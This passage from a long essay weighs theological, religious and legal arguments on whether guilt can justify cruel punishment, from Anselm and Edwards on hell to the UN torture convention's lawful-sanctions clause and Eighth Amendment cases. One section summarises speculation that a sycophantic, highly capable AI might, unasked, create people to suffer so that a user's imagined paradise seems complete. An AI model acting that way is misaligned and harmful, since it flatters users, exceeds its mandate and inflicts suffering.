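In *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"), a dialogue from the 1090s, Anselm starts from the rule that what a sinner owes must be in proportion to his guilt. His pupil Boso offers God repentance, self-denial, bodily suffering and obedience. Anselm argues that Boso already owes God all of these, and that even if he didn't, they would not make up for a single look against God's will. Boso later accepts that such a look is worse than an infinite number of worlds collapsing into nothing. Anselm aims to prove that only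 Christ, as both God and man, could settle a debt of this size. Anyone whose debt is not settled faces punishment, and no finite amount of it would be enough.

The New England preacher Jonathan Edwards, in *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, turned the idea into an argument in the eighteenth century. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The worse a crime is, the more punishment it deserves.
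2. A crime is worse the stronger the obligation it violates.
3. Our obligation to love, honour and obey someone depends on how lovely, honourable and authoritative that being is.
4. God is infinitely lovely, honourable and authoritative, so our obligation to him is infinite.
5. Every sin violates that obligation, so every sin is infinitely bad.
6. Every sin therefore deserves infinite punishment, and punishment that lasts forever is infinite.

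Edwards uses geometry to explain why even small sins count. An infinitely long line has no area, but if it has any breadth, its area is infinite. He also holds that the terribleness of a punishment is no argument against its justice if the punishment is proportionate to the crime. Most people appeal to proportionality to restrain punishment, but for Edwards it removes all restraint because the crime itself has no upper limit.

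Five centuries earlier, Thomas Aquinas had accepted only part of this reasoning in *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation). He thought that someone who commits a grave, or "mortal", sin turns away from God, who is an infinite good, and towards something finite, such as money. The punishment for turning away is the "pain of loss", which is infinite because the sinner has lost God. The punishment for turning towards money is the "pain of sense", which is finite, so Aquinas does not support torture of unlimited intensity.

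Aquinas does think the punishment lasts forever, but for a separate reason. He argues that a punishment has to match a sin in severity, not in duration. Murder takes a moment, and nobody thinks a murderer's sentence should be that short. The punishment should last as long as the disorder the sin created. A mortal sin destroys the sinner's love of God, and he cannot restore it by himself, just as a man who has lost his sight cannot restore it. Lesser, "venial" sins leave the love of God intact, so Aquinas assigns them only temporary punishment.

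### Finite sinners and equal sins

Critics of the argument usually begin with the victim's status. Aquinas mentions that it is worse to strike a sovereign than a private person. This was obvious to his readers, but few people now would punish a man more for robbing a duke than for robbing a cleaner. Defenders can reply that the relevant difference is one of kind, not rank. Killing a human being is worse than killing the neighbour's dog, and God is further above us than we are above dogs. But killing a human being is worse partly or wholly because of what the victim loses, and in traditional theology nobody can injure God. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most sins affect God only indirectly, through people who are precious to him, and it is not clear that status matters in such cases, since killing a saint's best friend seems no worse than killing a criminal's.

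Retributivists also have their own reason to object, because they hold that guilt depends on what the offender knew, intended and could control. A young man with schizophrenia who kills his mother because he believes she is an alien does not deserve punishment, however much her life was worth. Human beings know little about God and act under many illusions. The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams asks how anything such creatures do could deserve an infinite penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that followers of Augustine concede part of this when they say that Adam's sin was especially wicked because he had special advantages. People without those advantages must then be less guilty, even though they offend the same God.

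Augustine held that babies inherit guilt from Adam. Nearly all retributivists outside his tradition reject this, since a baby has done nothing, and most would treat an inherited defect as an excuse. Edwards answers that victims do not excuse people this way. A man who thinks his neighbour has cheated him will call the neighbour greedy by nature and think worse of him for it. This is a fair point about greedy adults, but it hardly applies to newborns.

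If every sin deserves infinite punishment, all sins also seem to deserve the same punishment. Aquinas noticed this problem, and it is one of his reasons for holding that the pain of sense is finite. The Stanford entry compares God to a king who executes jaywalkers as well as murderers. Using gentler methods to execute the jaywalkers would hardly make the king just.

Many Christians reply that hell has degrees, and Augustine thought that unbaptised babies would get the mildest punishment of all. Degrees of harshness preserve the ranking of crimes, but they don't make a liar's punishment fit the lie. Suppose that a liar suffers one unit of pain a day and a murderer suffers a thousand. The murderer is worse off each day, but in a thousand days the liar suffers as much as the murderer does in one. Because the liar's punishment never ends, his total pain will eventually exceed any finite amount,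 including all the pain the murderer ever caused.

If a human court used the infinite-offence argument to justify tormenting the commandant forever, the same argument would justify tormenting his judges, since they have also sinned.

### Continuing sin and free choice

Some defend an endless hell without infinite guilt by supposing that the sinning never stops. Aquinas quotes Pope Gregory the Great, who thought the wicked would like to live forever so that they could sin forever. More recent defenders often say that the damned really do go on sinning, for example by hating God, and that each new sin earns more punishment. On this view, at any moment they have committed only finitely many sins and suffered only a finite amount.

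This is a better argument than the one from God's infinite status, but it no longer explains hell's endlessness by people's earthly lives, which are the subject of Kvanvig's punishment thesis. It is also unclear why the damned deserve blame for their later sins if they are unable to stop sinning. If they can stop, some of them might, and then their punishment should end. Worse, the torment may keep them hating. On the same principle, a prison could hold anyone forever by torturing inmates and adding a year each time one cursed a guard.

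Many Christians now say that God doesn't send anyone to hell. C. S. Lewis wrote that "the doors of hell are locked on the inside". Psephizo's *Should we believe in hell?* quotes the 1992 Catechism of the Catholic Church, which teaches that people can be united with God only if they freely choose to love him.

Philosophers who take this view disagree about why anyone would keep refusing God. Richard Swinburne thinks a person's character can become permanently fixed on evil. William Lane Craig suggests that some people would reject God whatever he did for them. Andrei Buckareff and Allen Plug think God always allows people in hell to leave.

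The main objection to all of these views is that choosing hell looks too irrational to be free. If people in hell understand what they are missing, only a kind of madness could keep them there, and if they don't, God could go on teaching them. Jerry Walls replies that people can cling to a delusion that God could not remove without overriding their freedom. Whether a loving God should respect that freedom probably depends on whether people are more like his grown-up children or his infants, since a parent should not let a toddler choose to die.

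A freely chosen hell would be compatible with a ban on cruelty because nobody, including God, would be deliberately inflicting the suffering. On Buckareff and Plug's version, the sufferer could also leave. Such a hell would be no precedent for the commandant's judges, who would have to impose the confinement themselves.

### Annihilation, universal salvation and moral theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts Christian views by which of three claims they reject, since the claims cannot all be true: God wants to save everyone, God will save everyone he wants to save, and some people remain lost forever. Augustine's followers reject the first claim. Arminians, named after a Dutch theologian who emphasised free choice, reject the second. Universalists reject the third.

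Most universalists still expect the wicked to suffer for a while after death. The Victorian novelist and preacher George MacDonald thought this suffering could only be a means to something else, because punishment neither cancels a sin nor repairs the harm. For him, justice required the sinner to repent, the parties to forgive each other, and God to undo the damage, which in the case of murder means raising the dead. MacDonald therefore asks more of the commandant than a torturer does, since a man can suffer agony without ever being sorry. Someone who thinks the commandant simply deserves pain will still find this too soft.

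Annihilationists believe that some people are lost for good but eventually stop existing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Hell and Universalism* (2019) explains that the lost may first suffer for as long as their sins warrant. The evangelical theologian Clark Pinnock held that everlasting torment turns God into "a bloodthirsty monster who maintains an everlasting Auschwitz", and National Geographic (2016) quoted him in a report on how openly American evangelicals had begun to debate hell. Annihilation is surely a milder fate than endless agony. Courts treat execution as more severe than life in prison, which might suggest the opposite, but that ranking assumes that a prisoner's life is still worth something to him.

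In "Putting hell first", an article in the *Scottish Journal of Theology*, the theologian John Perry asks whether any moral theory makes eternal torment just. His subtitle refers to "the missing moral theory of damnation", and his title echoes the political theorist Judith Shklar, who argued for "putting cruelty first" among the vices. If cruelty is the worst thing that people do to each other, a defender of hell must explain why the same treatment is good when God does it.

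A theory that judges punishment by its results has great difficulty justifying an eternal hell. *The Evolution of Retribution* lists the usual benefits of punishment: deterrence, keeping offenders away from victims, reform, emotional release, reinforcing moral norms, preventing feuds, and reconciliation. People who can never leave hell cannot be reconciled with anyone, and reform would do them little good. Aquinas thought that fear of everlasting punishment keeps other people from sinning, but the article replies that a very long term would deter almost any crime, and gives two million years as an example of large but finite suffering. Leibniz suggested that damnation might make the universe more perfect. A follower of Kant would object that God would then be using the damned merely as a means to a better universe.

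That leaves positive retributivism, and the article accepts that Michael Moore is probably right to look for evidence for it in people's reactions to cases like that of Dostoevsky's nobleman. It then argues that evolution explains those reactions. In one-off, anonymous games, people give up real money to punish a player who treated them unfairly, even though they gain nothing. Evolutionary models suggest that this readiness to punish spread because others avoided provoking people who had it. If so, people feel that punishment is good in itself only because their ancestors' punishments had useful effects, and the feeling is poor evidence that it is.

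A retributivist can answer that eyesight also evolved because it was useful, and it is reliable. But eyesight was useful because it was accurate, whereas a vengeful temper would have frightened off rivals whether or not anyone deserved to suffer. The argument doesn't show that retributivism is false, and it might also undermine many moral beliefs that nobody wants to give up. But it does make strong feelings about the worst criminals a weak justification for something as extreme as endless torment.

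### Islam and Judaism

In the Quran (4:56), God gives unbelievers in hell new skin each time the old one burns through, so that they keep feeling the fire. According to other verses, they will stay there forever. Most Sunni scholars have concluded that hell never ends for unbelievers, but that sinful Muslims will leave it once they have been punished for their sins or someone has interceded for them. The Mu'tazilites, a rationalist school, were stricter about justice and held that Muslims who die without repenting of a grave sin never leave.

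Two of the most influential scholars of the fourteenth century challenged the majority view that hell is eternal. Ibn Taymiyya, in a treatise from the end of his life, argued that the Fire itself will pass away, and his student Ibn al-Qayyim developed the case at length. They relied partly on the Quran, which says that the wretched will stay in the Fire as long as the heavens and the earth last, "except as your Lord wills" (11:107), and elsewhere that they will stay for "ages" (78:23). They also argued that mercy belongs to God's nature and outweighs his anger, so paradise can last forever, but punishment serves a purpose and should end when it has cleansed the sinner. Ibn al-Qayyim finally left the matter to God's will. Their contemporary Taqi al-Din al-Subki wrote a refutation insisting that Muslims had already reached a consensus on an eternal Fire. About a century earlier, the Sufi thinker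 Ibn Arabi had suggested that people will stay in the Fire forever but it will eventually stop hurting them.

Ibn Taymiyya is better known for his severity, and modern militants often quote him, but he doubted that hell is eternal. His argument shows that someone can take every verse about the Fire literally, including those about burning skin, and still think that a just punishment must end.

Rabbinic Judaism sets a much shorter term. According to the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, the judgement of the wicked in Gehinnom lasts twelve months. By custom, mourners recite the Kaddish prayer for a parent for only eleven months, to avoid implying that the parent was wicked enough to need all twelve.

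The Talmud repeats the twelve-month limit for ordinary sinners, after which their bodies and souls burn up and the wind scatters the ash under the feet of the righteous. But heretics, informers, people who deny the resurrection, and some others remain in Gehinnom for generation after generation. For some of them, the offence was believing the wrong thing. One rabbi in the Talmud denied that there will be a Gehinnom in the world to come, and the medieval philosopher Maimonides thought that the worst punishment is for the soul to perish.

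### Buddhism and Hinduism

Buddhist and Hindu hells are usually temporary, because everyone who goes there is eventually reborn somewhere else, but the terms can be enormous. 1000-Word Philosophy mentions Buddhist traditions in which a stay in Naraka, the Sanskrit name for hell, can last millions of years unless the bodhisattva Kṣitigarbha helps the sufferer to leave sooner. An early Buddhist discourse describes a huge cartload of sesame seeds from which someone removes one seed every hundred years. The cart would be empty before the shortest term in the discourse ended. A rule against eternal punishment would permit all of these terms, so a ban that limited only duration would protect people very poorly.

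In Buddhism these punishments usually follow from karma, the process by which deeds produce their own results, and need no sentence from a god. In another early discourse, Yama, the king of the dead, questions the wicked man before wardens torture him with hot iron, but the man stays alive only until his bad deeds have run their course. The wardens posed a problem, because if they were real beings, they were doing something terrible and should expect a hell of their own. The philosopher Vasubandhu, who lived around the fourth or fifth century, argued that nobody commits the torture. Anyone born in such a place would be in too much pain to torture others, he reasoned, so the wardens must be appearances produced by the victims' own karma.

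Hindu texts describe many hells, each suited to a particular kind of wrong. The *Bhagavata Purana* lists twenty-eight. People normally leave when they have used up their bad karma. The famous exception is the thirteenth-century theologian Madhva, who taught that some souls are by nature bound for endless misery.

The Laws of Manu, an ancient Hindu legal text, connect these punishments with human courts. According to Manu, a criminal whom the king has punished becomes pure and goes to heaven like a good man. The king's punishment can spare the criminal a worse one later, and a judge who believed this might regard a brutal sentence as a kindness.

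### Whether human beings may punish as God does

Paul tells Christians in the Letter to the Romans not to avenge themselves, because God has said "Vengeance is mine" (12:19). A few lines later he calls the ruler God's servant, who carries a sword and punishes wrongdoers. Christians have therefore generally thought that private people must leave revenge to God while governments may punish. Aquinas says a just punishment may come from God or from man. The infinite-offence argument also limits human punishment, because Edwards distinguishes God's judgement from "a finite punishment, such as finite judges can inflict".

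Augustine defended the doctrine of everlasting fire, but he also wanted limits on human punishment. Around 412, a Roman official named Marcellinus was trying members of a rival Christian group who had murdered one priest and mutilated another. Augustine wrote to ask him not to inflict the same injuries on the guilty. He also praised Marcellinus for obtaining their confessions by beating them with rods rather than using the rack, iron claws or flames. The beatings were torture by modern standards, but Augustine clearly did not think that a Christian judge should imitate the punishments of hell.

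Islamic tradition contains a more specific prohibition, against punishing people with fire. In a hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds) from Bukhari's collection, Muhammad orders a party of men to burn two enemies. Before they leave, he tells them to kill the two men in some other way, because only God punishes with fire. In another report, the caliph Ali has burned some heretics. Ibn Abbas, the Prophet's cousin, says he would have killed them without burning them, since the Prophet forbade people to punish with God's punishment.

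So the prohibition restricts the method but leaves the death penalty for heresy in place. It also does not cover the other physical penalties of classical Islamic law, such as flogging and amputation. Jurists disagreed about exceptions, particularly whether one may burn a man who has burned others. The Islamic State appealed to retaliation in kind when it burned a captured Jordanian pilot alive in 2015. Muslim scholars around the world condemned the killing, many quoting the hadith.

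Christians had no equally direct rule against punishment by fire, and for several centuries they burned heretics. Church courts decided who was a heretic and handed the person over to the secular authorities, who carried out the burning. An English statute of 1401 required heretics to be burned in a high place to frighten others. In 1520, Pope Leo X listed among Martin Luther's errors his statement that burning heretics was against the will of the Holy Spirit. Those involved could say that they were protecting other people's souls or giving the heretic a last reason to repent, without claiming God's right to punish forever, and the verse about vengeance did not stop them.

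The belief that ultimate punishment belongs to God has therefore prevented less cruelty than one might hope. It seems to restrain people who openly want to take God's place best, and officials who see themselves as his servants badly. A believer can sign an anti-cruelty rule without giving anything up, because the rule restrains human beings and leaves God to deal with the commandant after death. But a believer who thinks God punishes through the state might want an exemption for the state.

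### The fear that believers might build a hell

No one in the past could have made a hell that lasted. The essay on ideological fanaticism considers what might happen if advanced AI made it possible. Its writers say that, to their knowledge, no serious theologian has ever advocated creating one, and that most would consider the idea blasphemous. They are worried about people who misread their religion, or who want a religious excuse for sadism. (Some of the people they surveyed did say they would want such a place to exist.)

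The essay describes a few ways this could happen. Some believers might try to make scripture come true. The Islamic State, for example, put great effort into holding Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because a hadith names it as the site of a final battle. A fanatic with powerful enough technology might regard building both a paradise and a hell as an act of faith. New religious movements might also arise around the technology itself, with doctrines nobody can foresee.

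An AI might even create a hell without being told to. Chatbots already tend to tell users what they want to hear. The essay imagines a far more capable system that reshapes the world to match its user's beliefs, and perhaps lets him think that God did it. If the user expected the saved to watch the damned suffer, as some religious texts describe, the AI might create people to suffer so that his paradise would seem complete.

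The essay presents all this as speculation, and there are good reasons to doubt the scripture-fulfilling version especially. A person who is certain that God has prepared a hell has no need to build one. The project makes sense mainly to someone who suspects that the wicked will otherwise go unpunished, so it may appeal less to orthodox believers than to people who no longer trust divine justice but still want punishment. Such people need not be religious. The essay quotes the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his compassionate view of human behaviour, who admits to a fantasy in which Hitler suffers so badly that each moment feels like an infinity in hell.

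## The treaty clause that excludes lawful punishment from torture

The United Nations adopted its Convention against Torture in 1984, and most of the world's states have since joined it. Article 1 defines torture as severe physical or mental pain or suffering that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as extracting a confession, intimidating the victim or punishing him. A public official must inflict it, instigate it or at least consent to it. The last sentence of the definition excludes pain "arising only from, inherent in or incidental to lawful sanctions." Lawyers call this the lawful-sanctions clause, and it is the obvious model for anyone who wants to exempt punishment from a ban on cruelty.

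Unlike an exemption for deserved punishment, the clause doesn't mention guilt, desert or proportionality, and requires only that the sanction be lawful. If a state's own law settles that, a flogging for breaking a fast is as exempt as a flogging for murder. Most retributivists would themselves object to such a clause, since it could exempt punishments that nobody deserves. Its scope depends on whose law decides what is lawful, which the treaty doesn't specify.

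### How the clause lost its limit

Before the treaty, the UN General Assembly (1975) had already excluded lawful sanctions from its definition of torture in a non-binding declaration, but only "to the extent consistent with the Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners." Rule 31 of those 1955 rules forbids corporal punishment, dark cells and all cruel punishments for breaches of prison discipline, so a prison that whipped inmates for insolence could not use the exclusion.

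Sweden kept this limit when it proposed a draft treaty in 1978. Several governments wanted to remove the reference to the prison rules, according to the summary of comments in the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Question of the human rights of all persons subjected to any form* (1978). Denmark pointed out that the rules were not legally binding and suggested referring more generally to international rules on the treatment of people deprived of their liberty. Karapetyan's *A Recurring Phenomenon* (2016) recounts that an association of criminal lawyers had proposed a much tighter wording, which would have excluded from the definition of torture only lawful sanctions "not constituting cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment".

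A working group took up the draft in 1979. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Informe del Grupo de Trabajo sobre un proyecto de convención* (1979), the Spanish text of the group's report, opponents of referring to the prison rules said that the rules dealt only with prison discipline, had no legal force and did not protect people awaiting trial. Some delegates replied that the exclusion was too broad without the reference and should then be removed entirely. Others wanted to mention "existing international standards" instead. The group broadly agreed that, as no specific standards existed, it would be unwise to refer to general principles. It then adopted a revised Swedish text that set no limit on the exclusion. Five years later, the commission's *Report of the Working Group on a Draft Convention against Torture* (1984) did not include Article 1 in its list of articles that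 delegates still had to settle.

The complaint about prison discipline was fair. Rules on disciplining inmates don't govern which sentences a court may pass, so even the original limit might not have prevented a judge from ordering a flogging. But that limit did give the clause an outside standard, and the delegates removed it without agreeing on another.

In the Spanish report's version of the original Swedish draft, the exclusion covers only pain that results from lawful deprivation of liberty ("privación legítima de la libertad"). The revised draft has "sanciones legítimas", and the treaty's final French and Spanish texts, which are as authoritative as the English one, both use words that can mean "legitimate" as well as "lawful". This supports the view that a parliament's approval is not enough to make a punishment lawful in the treaty's sense. The support is limited because the English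 draft referred to "lawful sanctions" from the start, and the different Spanish wording may have come from a translator.

### Why states wanted an exclusion

A treaty that lists punishment among the purposes of torture has to account for lawful imprisonment. A life sentence can cause severe mental suffering, and officials impose it intentionally, in order to punish. Without an exclusion, a prisoner could argue that his sentence met every part of the definition. The Soviet Union raised the general problem in 1978, saying that every state punishes offenders, so the treaty had to distinguish the measures a state may legitimately use from those too cruel to accept.

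The United States gave a more political reason, that it would be "inappropriate and politically unacceptable" to use the treaty against punishments that one culture practises and another disapproves of. But it did not want to exempt every punishment that a state might legalise. Its draft counted as torture any sanctions that a state imposed "under colour of law but in flagrant disregard of accepted international standards".

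Later writers have often explained the clause as a concession to states that flog or amputate under Islamic law. Karapetyan cites Chris Ingelse, who wrote a study of the treaty's monitoring committee and thinks that removing the prison rules gave these states an unforeseen opening and made them willing to ratify. That may well have been the effect, but it does not fully explain the motive, because the recorded objections were largely technical and the plea for cultural tolerance came from the United States. Several former British colonies also kept whipping and caning as legal punishments.

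### What "lawful" might mean

Suppose a parliament allows courts to sentence murderers to be boiled alive, and a court passes this sentence after a fair trial. On a domestic reading of the clause, "lawful" means permitted by the state's own law, so the boiling is not torture, since the pain is also "inherent in" the sanction. But if guards beat the man on his way to the cauldron, they would be torturing him, because the beating is not part of his sentence. It would be strange for a treaty to prohibit the beating while allowing the boiling.

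On an international reading, the punishment must also be lawful under international law. This protects the murderer but leaves the clause with very little effect. International law already prohibits torture and cruel punishment, so a punishment severe enough to need the exclusion would be unlawful and would not qualify for it. Lawyers usually assume that negotiators include a sentence for a reason, which counts against any reading that makes it pointless.

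The UN's Special Rapporteurs on torture, independent experts who investigate and report on complaints, have developed the international reading. The first, Peter Kooijmans, placed corporal punishment in a "grey zone" between torture and lesser ill-treatment. His successor, Nigel Rodley, regularly appealed to governments not to carry out sentences of corporal punishment. Saudi Arabia disputed his authority to do so, and he answered in his next annual report.

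Rodley (1997), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, held that "lawful sanctions" must mean punishments "widely accepted as legitimate by the international community", such as imprisonment in decent conditions. On this reading, the clause makes clear that an ordinary prison sentence is not torture, but it does not exempt stoning, flogging or amputation.

Rodley's best argument is that these acts would plainly be illegal if a policeman used them on a suspect, and that a law or a judge's order cannot make them acceptable. Otherwise a state could legalise any physical punishment, "no matter how torturous and cruel". He also pointed out that the treaty names punishment as one of the purposes of torture. This argument is weaker, because a policeman who beats a suspected thief to teach him a lesson is also punishing him, so the word "punishment" would still have a use even if the clause exempted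 every court sentence.

He added that cruel punishments are by definition not lawful sanctions, because other rules prohibit them. This argument works well against a state bound by those rules. Finally, he relied on the principle that a state may not use its national law to excuse a breach of international law. A defender of the domestic reading could reply that there is no breach to excuse, because the treaty itself leaves the question to national law. But the defender would then have to accept the boiling as well, which very few lawyers would do.

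Manfred Nowak, who held the same post from 2004 to 2010, went further. Karapetyan quotes the conclusion in his treaty commentary that the clause "has no scope of application and must simply be ignored." She thinks that it may still matter for the psychological effects of a prison sentence, but that it never covers corporal punishment. Rodley's reading seems better than Nowak's, because an interpreter should not ignore a sentence that states agreed to. But Rodley's test depends on what most states accept, so it might permit flogging if the practice became common again. He would then have to rely on the separate ban on cruel punishment.

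A few states recorded their own views when they ratified. The Netherlands and Luxembourg declared that a sanction must be lawful under both national and international law. The United States, which ratified in 1994, took a middle position. In a formal understanding, it defined "sanctions" to include court-imposed penalties and other enforcement actions authorised by American law, but added that no state may use its domestic sanctions to defeat the treaty's purpose of prohibiting torture. This reading exempts a prison term but not boiling, and it is unclear whether it exempts twenty strokes of a cane. A separate American understanding protects the death penalty. Each of these statements gives one government's reading of the treaty, which other governments need not share.

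### The Committee against Torture and Article 16

The Convention set up the Committee against Torture, a body of ten experts, to review how states apply it. For about a decade the Committee avoided the clause. Karapetyan gives several examples. When the Committee asked Mexico why its law excluded legitimate sanctions from torture, the Mexican delegation did not answer. Afghanistan and Tunisia largely ignored questions about corporal punishment, and the Committee did not press them. In 1990 the Netherlands asked the Committee what the clause meant and got no reply.

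The Committee became firmer in the late 1990s. In 1997 it told Namibia to abolish corporal punishment promptly. In 2001 it considered Zambia, whose prison law specified the length of the cane, and found that caning violated Article 16 regardless of its length.

Article 16 requires states to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment that does not amount to torture. It has no exclusion for lawful sanctions. So even if the clause means that a court-ordered flogging is not torture, the flogging can still violate Article 16. This has been very useful to the Committee, which can condemn a punishment without deciding what the clause means. Karapetyan suspects that the Committee sometimes relied on Article 16 alone for that reason.

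However, Article 16 gives weaker protection. The treaty expressly requires states to make torture a crime, to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory, and to accept no emergency as an excuse, but it doesn't expressly extend these duties to lesser ill-treatment. Article 3 forbids states to send people to countries where they are in danger of torture, but it also leaves out cruel punishment, an omission that Canada and Spain complained about during the final negotiations. For example, a thief might flee abroad after a court sentences him to lose a hand. No party to the treaty may send him back if amputation is torture, but if it is a lawful sanction, only some other law could protect him.

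Governments can also narrow their obligations under Article 16. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that limits the article to what the US Constitution already forbids, including under the Eighth Amendment.

### Flogging and amputation as court sentences

Jamaica tried the simplest version of the domestic argument before a different body, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant's ban on torture and cruel punishment does not exclude lawful sanctions. *George Osbourne v. Jamaica* (2000) concerns a man whom a Jamaican court convicted of armed robbery and wounding and sentenced to fifteen years' hard labour and ten strokes of a tamarind switch.

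Osbourne's lawyers described how prison staff had carried out an earlier sentence of this kind. Warders blindfolded the prisoner, made him undress below the waist, strapped him over a barrel and whipped him, with some twenty-five of them in the room. On this point, Jamaica argued only that its constitution protected its flogging laws from challenge.

The Human Rights Committee answered that a state cannot justify a sentence under the Covenant by showing that its own law permits it. It also held that corporal punishment violates the Covenant for any crime, "however brutal it may be". It found that Jamaica had broken the Covenant by imposing the sentence, even before carrying it out. The committee asked Jamaica not to whip Osbourne and to repeal the laws that allowed corporal punishment. Jamaica passed an act against flogging and whipping in 2013, according to World Corporal Punishment Research.

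The phrase about brutality shows that the committee treated what Osbourne deserved as irrelevant, rather than finding that he deserved something milder. The same rule would protect the camp commandant from a whipping. But the case is a limited precedent for the clause, because the committee had no such clause to interpret and called the whipping cruel, inhuman and degrading without deciding whether it was torture.

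Two regional bodies did use the word "torture" in cases about flogging. Karapetyan reports that in 2003 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights considered the case of students in Sudan who had received between 25 and 40 lashes for offences against public order, partly because of their clothes. The Commission said that a right to inflict such punishment would be "tantamount to sanctioning State sponsored torture". In 2005 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that flogging a man in Trinidad with a cat-o'-nine-tails was a form of torture. The Americas' own torture convention also excludes lawful measures, but not if they involve the acts or methods that the treaty prohibits, a proviso that would have solved most of the problem in the UN text.

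#### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia joined the UN Convention in 1997, and the Committee against Torture reviewed its record in 2002. Its delegation defended corporal punishment by saying that judges and doctors supervised it and took account of the offender's health. Supervision may keep a man alive when his hand is cut off, but the sentence is still a mutilation. The Committee concluded that flogging and amputation were incompatible with the Convention.

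In 2016 the Committee went further and told Saudi Arabia to abolish these punishments because they "amount to torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment". Saudi courts had imposed them under Saudi law, so the Committee could not have called them torture if it accepted the domestic reading. It has never set out a general interpretation of the clause, but its demand to Saudi Arabia is a fairly clear answer to the question the Netherlands asked in 1990.

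Some governments argue that Islamic law requires these punishments and therefore overrides the treaty. Rodley did not claim to be competent to interpret religious law, but he observed that Islamic scholars disagree about what states must do, and that the overwhelming majority of states in the Organization of the Islamic Conference had no corporal punishment in their laws. That number won't persuade a believer who thinks that God has commanded amputation for theft, but it does show that Muslim states can comply with the ban. In 2020, Saudi Arabia's Supreme Court told judges to replace flogging with fines or prison where the sentence was at their discretion, though fixed religious penalties remained.

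#### Afghanistan

Afghanistan joined the Convention in 1987 and is still bound by it under the Taliban, who took power in 2021. Their courts order floggings for theft, sex outside marriage and many other offences. KabulNow (2026) reported that UN experts, using figures from the Taliban's Supreme Court, counted at least 1,110 people flogged in 2025, nearly twice the number for 2024. Of the 2025 victims, 170 were women.

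The *Update on human rights in Afghanistan* (2026) from UNAMA, the UN mission in the country, documents court-ordered corporal punishment of at least 312 people, including four boys, between January and March 2026. In one case, court officials lashed five men and three women 39 times each on the grounds of a high school. The mission's next update, covering April to June, includes public floggings of people who had broken a fast, according to Global Issues' *A hijab inspection, a slap, a warning letter* (2026).

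The mission documented only 28 cases from July to September, according to the Persian-language site Afghan Paper (2026). The number is probably low because less information is available, not because punishments have become rarer. The Taliban's Supreme Court used to announce punishments almost every day but stopped on 22 April, so outsiders now have far less to count.

These floggings outwardly resemble lawful sanctions. Judges convict and sentence people, and a report to the UN Human Rights Council (2026) mentions a January 2026 decree that gave the courts new rules of criminal procedure. On the domestic reading, the main doubt would be whether the decrees of a government that almost no state recognises count as law.

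Another objection is that the trials are unfair. NPR's *Whatever happened to the Taliban threat* (2026) quotes Haydee Dijkstal, a human rights lawyer who analysed cases collected by an Afghan organisation. None of the defendants had proper legal representation or a chance to present a defence. This is a serious injustice but a poor basis for calling the floggings torture, because the Taliban could appoint defence lawyers and still flog just as many people. Dijkstal also argues that a punishment which itself violates human rights cannot be lawful. This argument would apply even after a perfect trial.

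### How far the clause has weakened the ban

The clause has done less harm than its wording would allow. The governments that benefit from it have mostly used it to keep punishments they already had, and the bodies that interpret human-rights law have nearly all refused to let a state's own law decide whether a punishment is exempt. But the clause gave those governments a respectable argument and helped keep the Committee against Torture quiet for years, and it still leaves people who flee such punishments less certain of protection.

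The clause may also have had a benefit. If Ingelse is right, some states would have stayed out of the treaty without it, and the Committee could not have examined their laws. Saudi Arabia had to send a delegation to defend amputation in front of experts, who then told it to stop. This benefit is hard to weigh because nobody can tell which states would have refused a stricter text. Several states that flog or amputate joined without any reservation about those punishments, perhaps because they thought the clause already covered them.

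Almost everything that has limited the clause lies outside it. Article 16 and the Covenant prohibit cruel punishment without exempting lawful sanctions. International committees and courts, whose members don't answer to the government that ordered the flogging, decide what the words mean. Most states no longer flog or amputate, which is why Rodley could say that such punishments lack general acceptance. Because of these limits, the Taliban can't make a flogging in Afghanistan permissible under the treaty merely by writing it into law, though they can still carry it out.

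A charter for distant settlements that borrowed only Article 1 would have none of these protections. If it also left its interpretation to each settlement, the commandant's judges would decide whether "lawful" meant lawful under their own law. The drafters could avoid this by omitting the clause and stating that ordinary imprisonment is not torture, which is all that states needed the clause to establish.

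## Two courts on what the worst offenders may be made to suffer

Two other bans on cruelty explicitly cover punishment. The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, forbids torture and any inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment. Neither has anything like the lawful-sanctions clause, so judges have had to decide whether a terrible crime can make a terrible punishment acceptable.

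### Dignity and desert in the Eighth Amendment

The American legal scholar Youngjae Lee (2008), in *Desert and the Eighth Amendment*, argues that courts use the amendment in two ways. Under the "dignity model", they forbid some punishments, such as crucifixion, drawing and quartering, and torture, however heinous the crime. A judge can apply this limit without knowing anything about the prisoner. Under the "desert model", courts forbid a punishment because it is more than a certain kind of offender deserves, which requires a judge to consider what the offender did and how far he was to blame. Lee thinks desert best explains three Supreme Court rulings that bar the death penalty for raping an adult, for people with intellectual disabilities, and for crimes committed before the age of eighteen.

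The choice of model matters most for the worst offenders. The dignity model protects a camp commandant from the rack as fully as it protects a pickpocket. The desert model permits more suffering for greater guilt, so it protects the pickpocket from nearly everything but gives less protection to a commandant who murdered thousands of people.

In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), desert served as an upper limit on punishment. A Louisiana jury had sentenced Patrick Kennedy to death for raping his eight-year-old stepdaughter. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that no state may execute someone for raping a child if he did not kill the child or intend to. Only six states had laws allowing it, and no state had executed anyone for rape since 1964. The majority also judged for itself that such a crime, however devastating, does not compare with murder in severity and irrevocability. It left open whether death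 might be acceptable for treason, espionage or terrorism.

The ruling also rests on grounds other than desert. The majority worried that young children make unreliable witnesses, and that a rapist who already faces execution for the rape has less reason to leave his victim alive. It also warned that when the law punishes by death, it "risks its own sudden descent into brutality", a risk that would remain even if the offender deserved to die.

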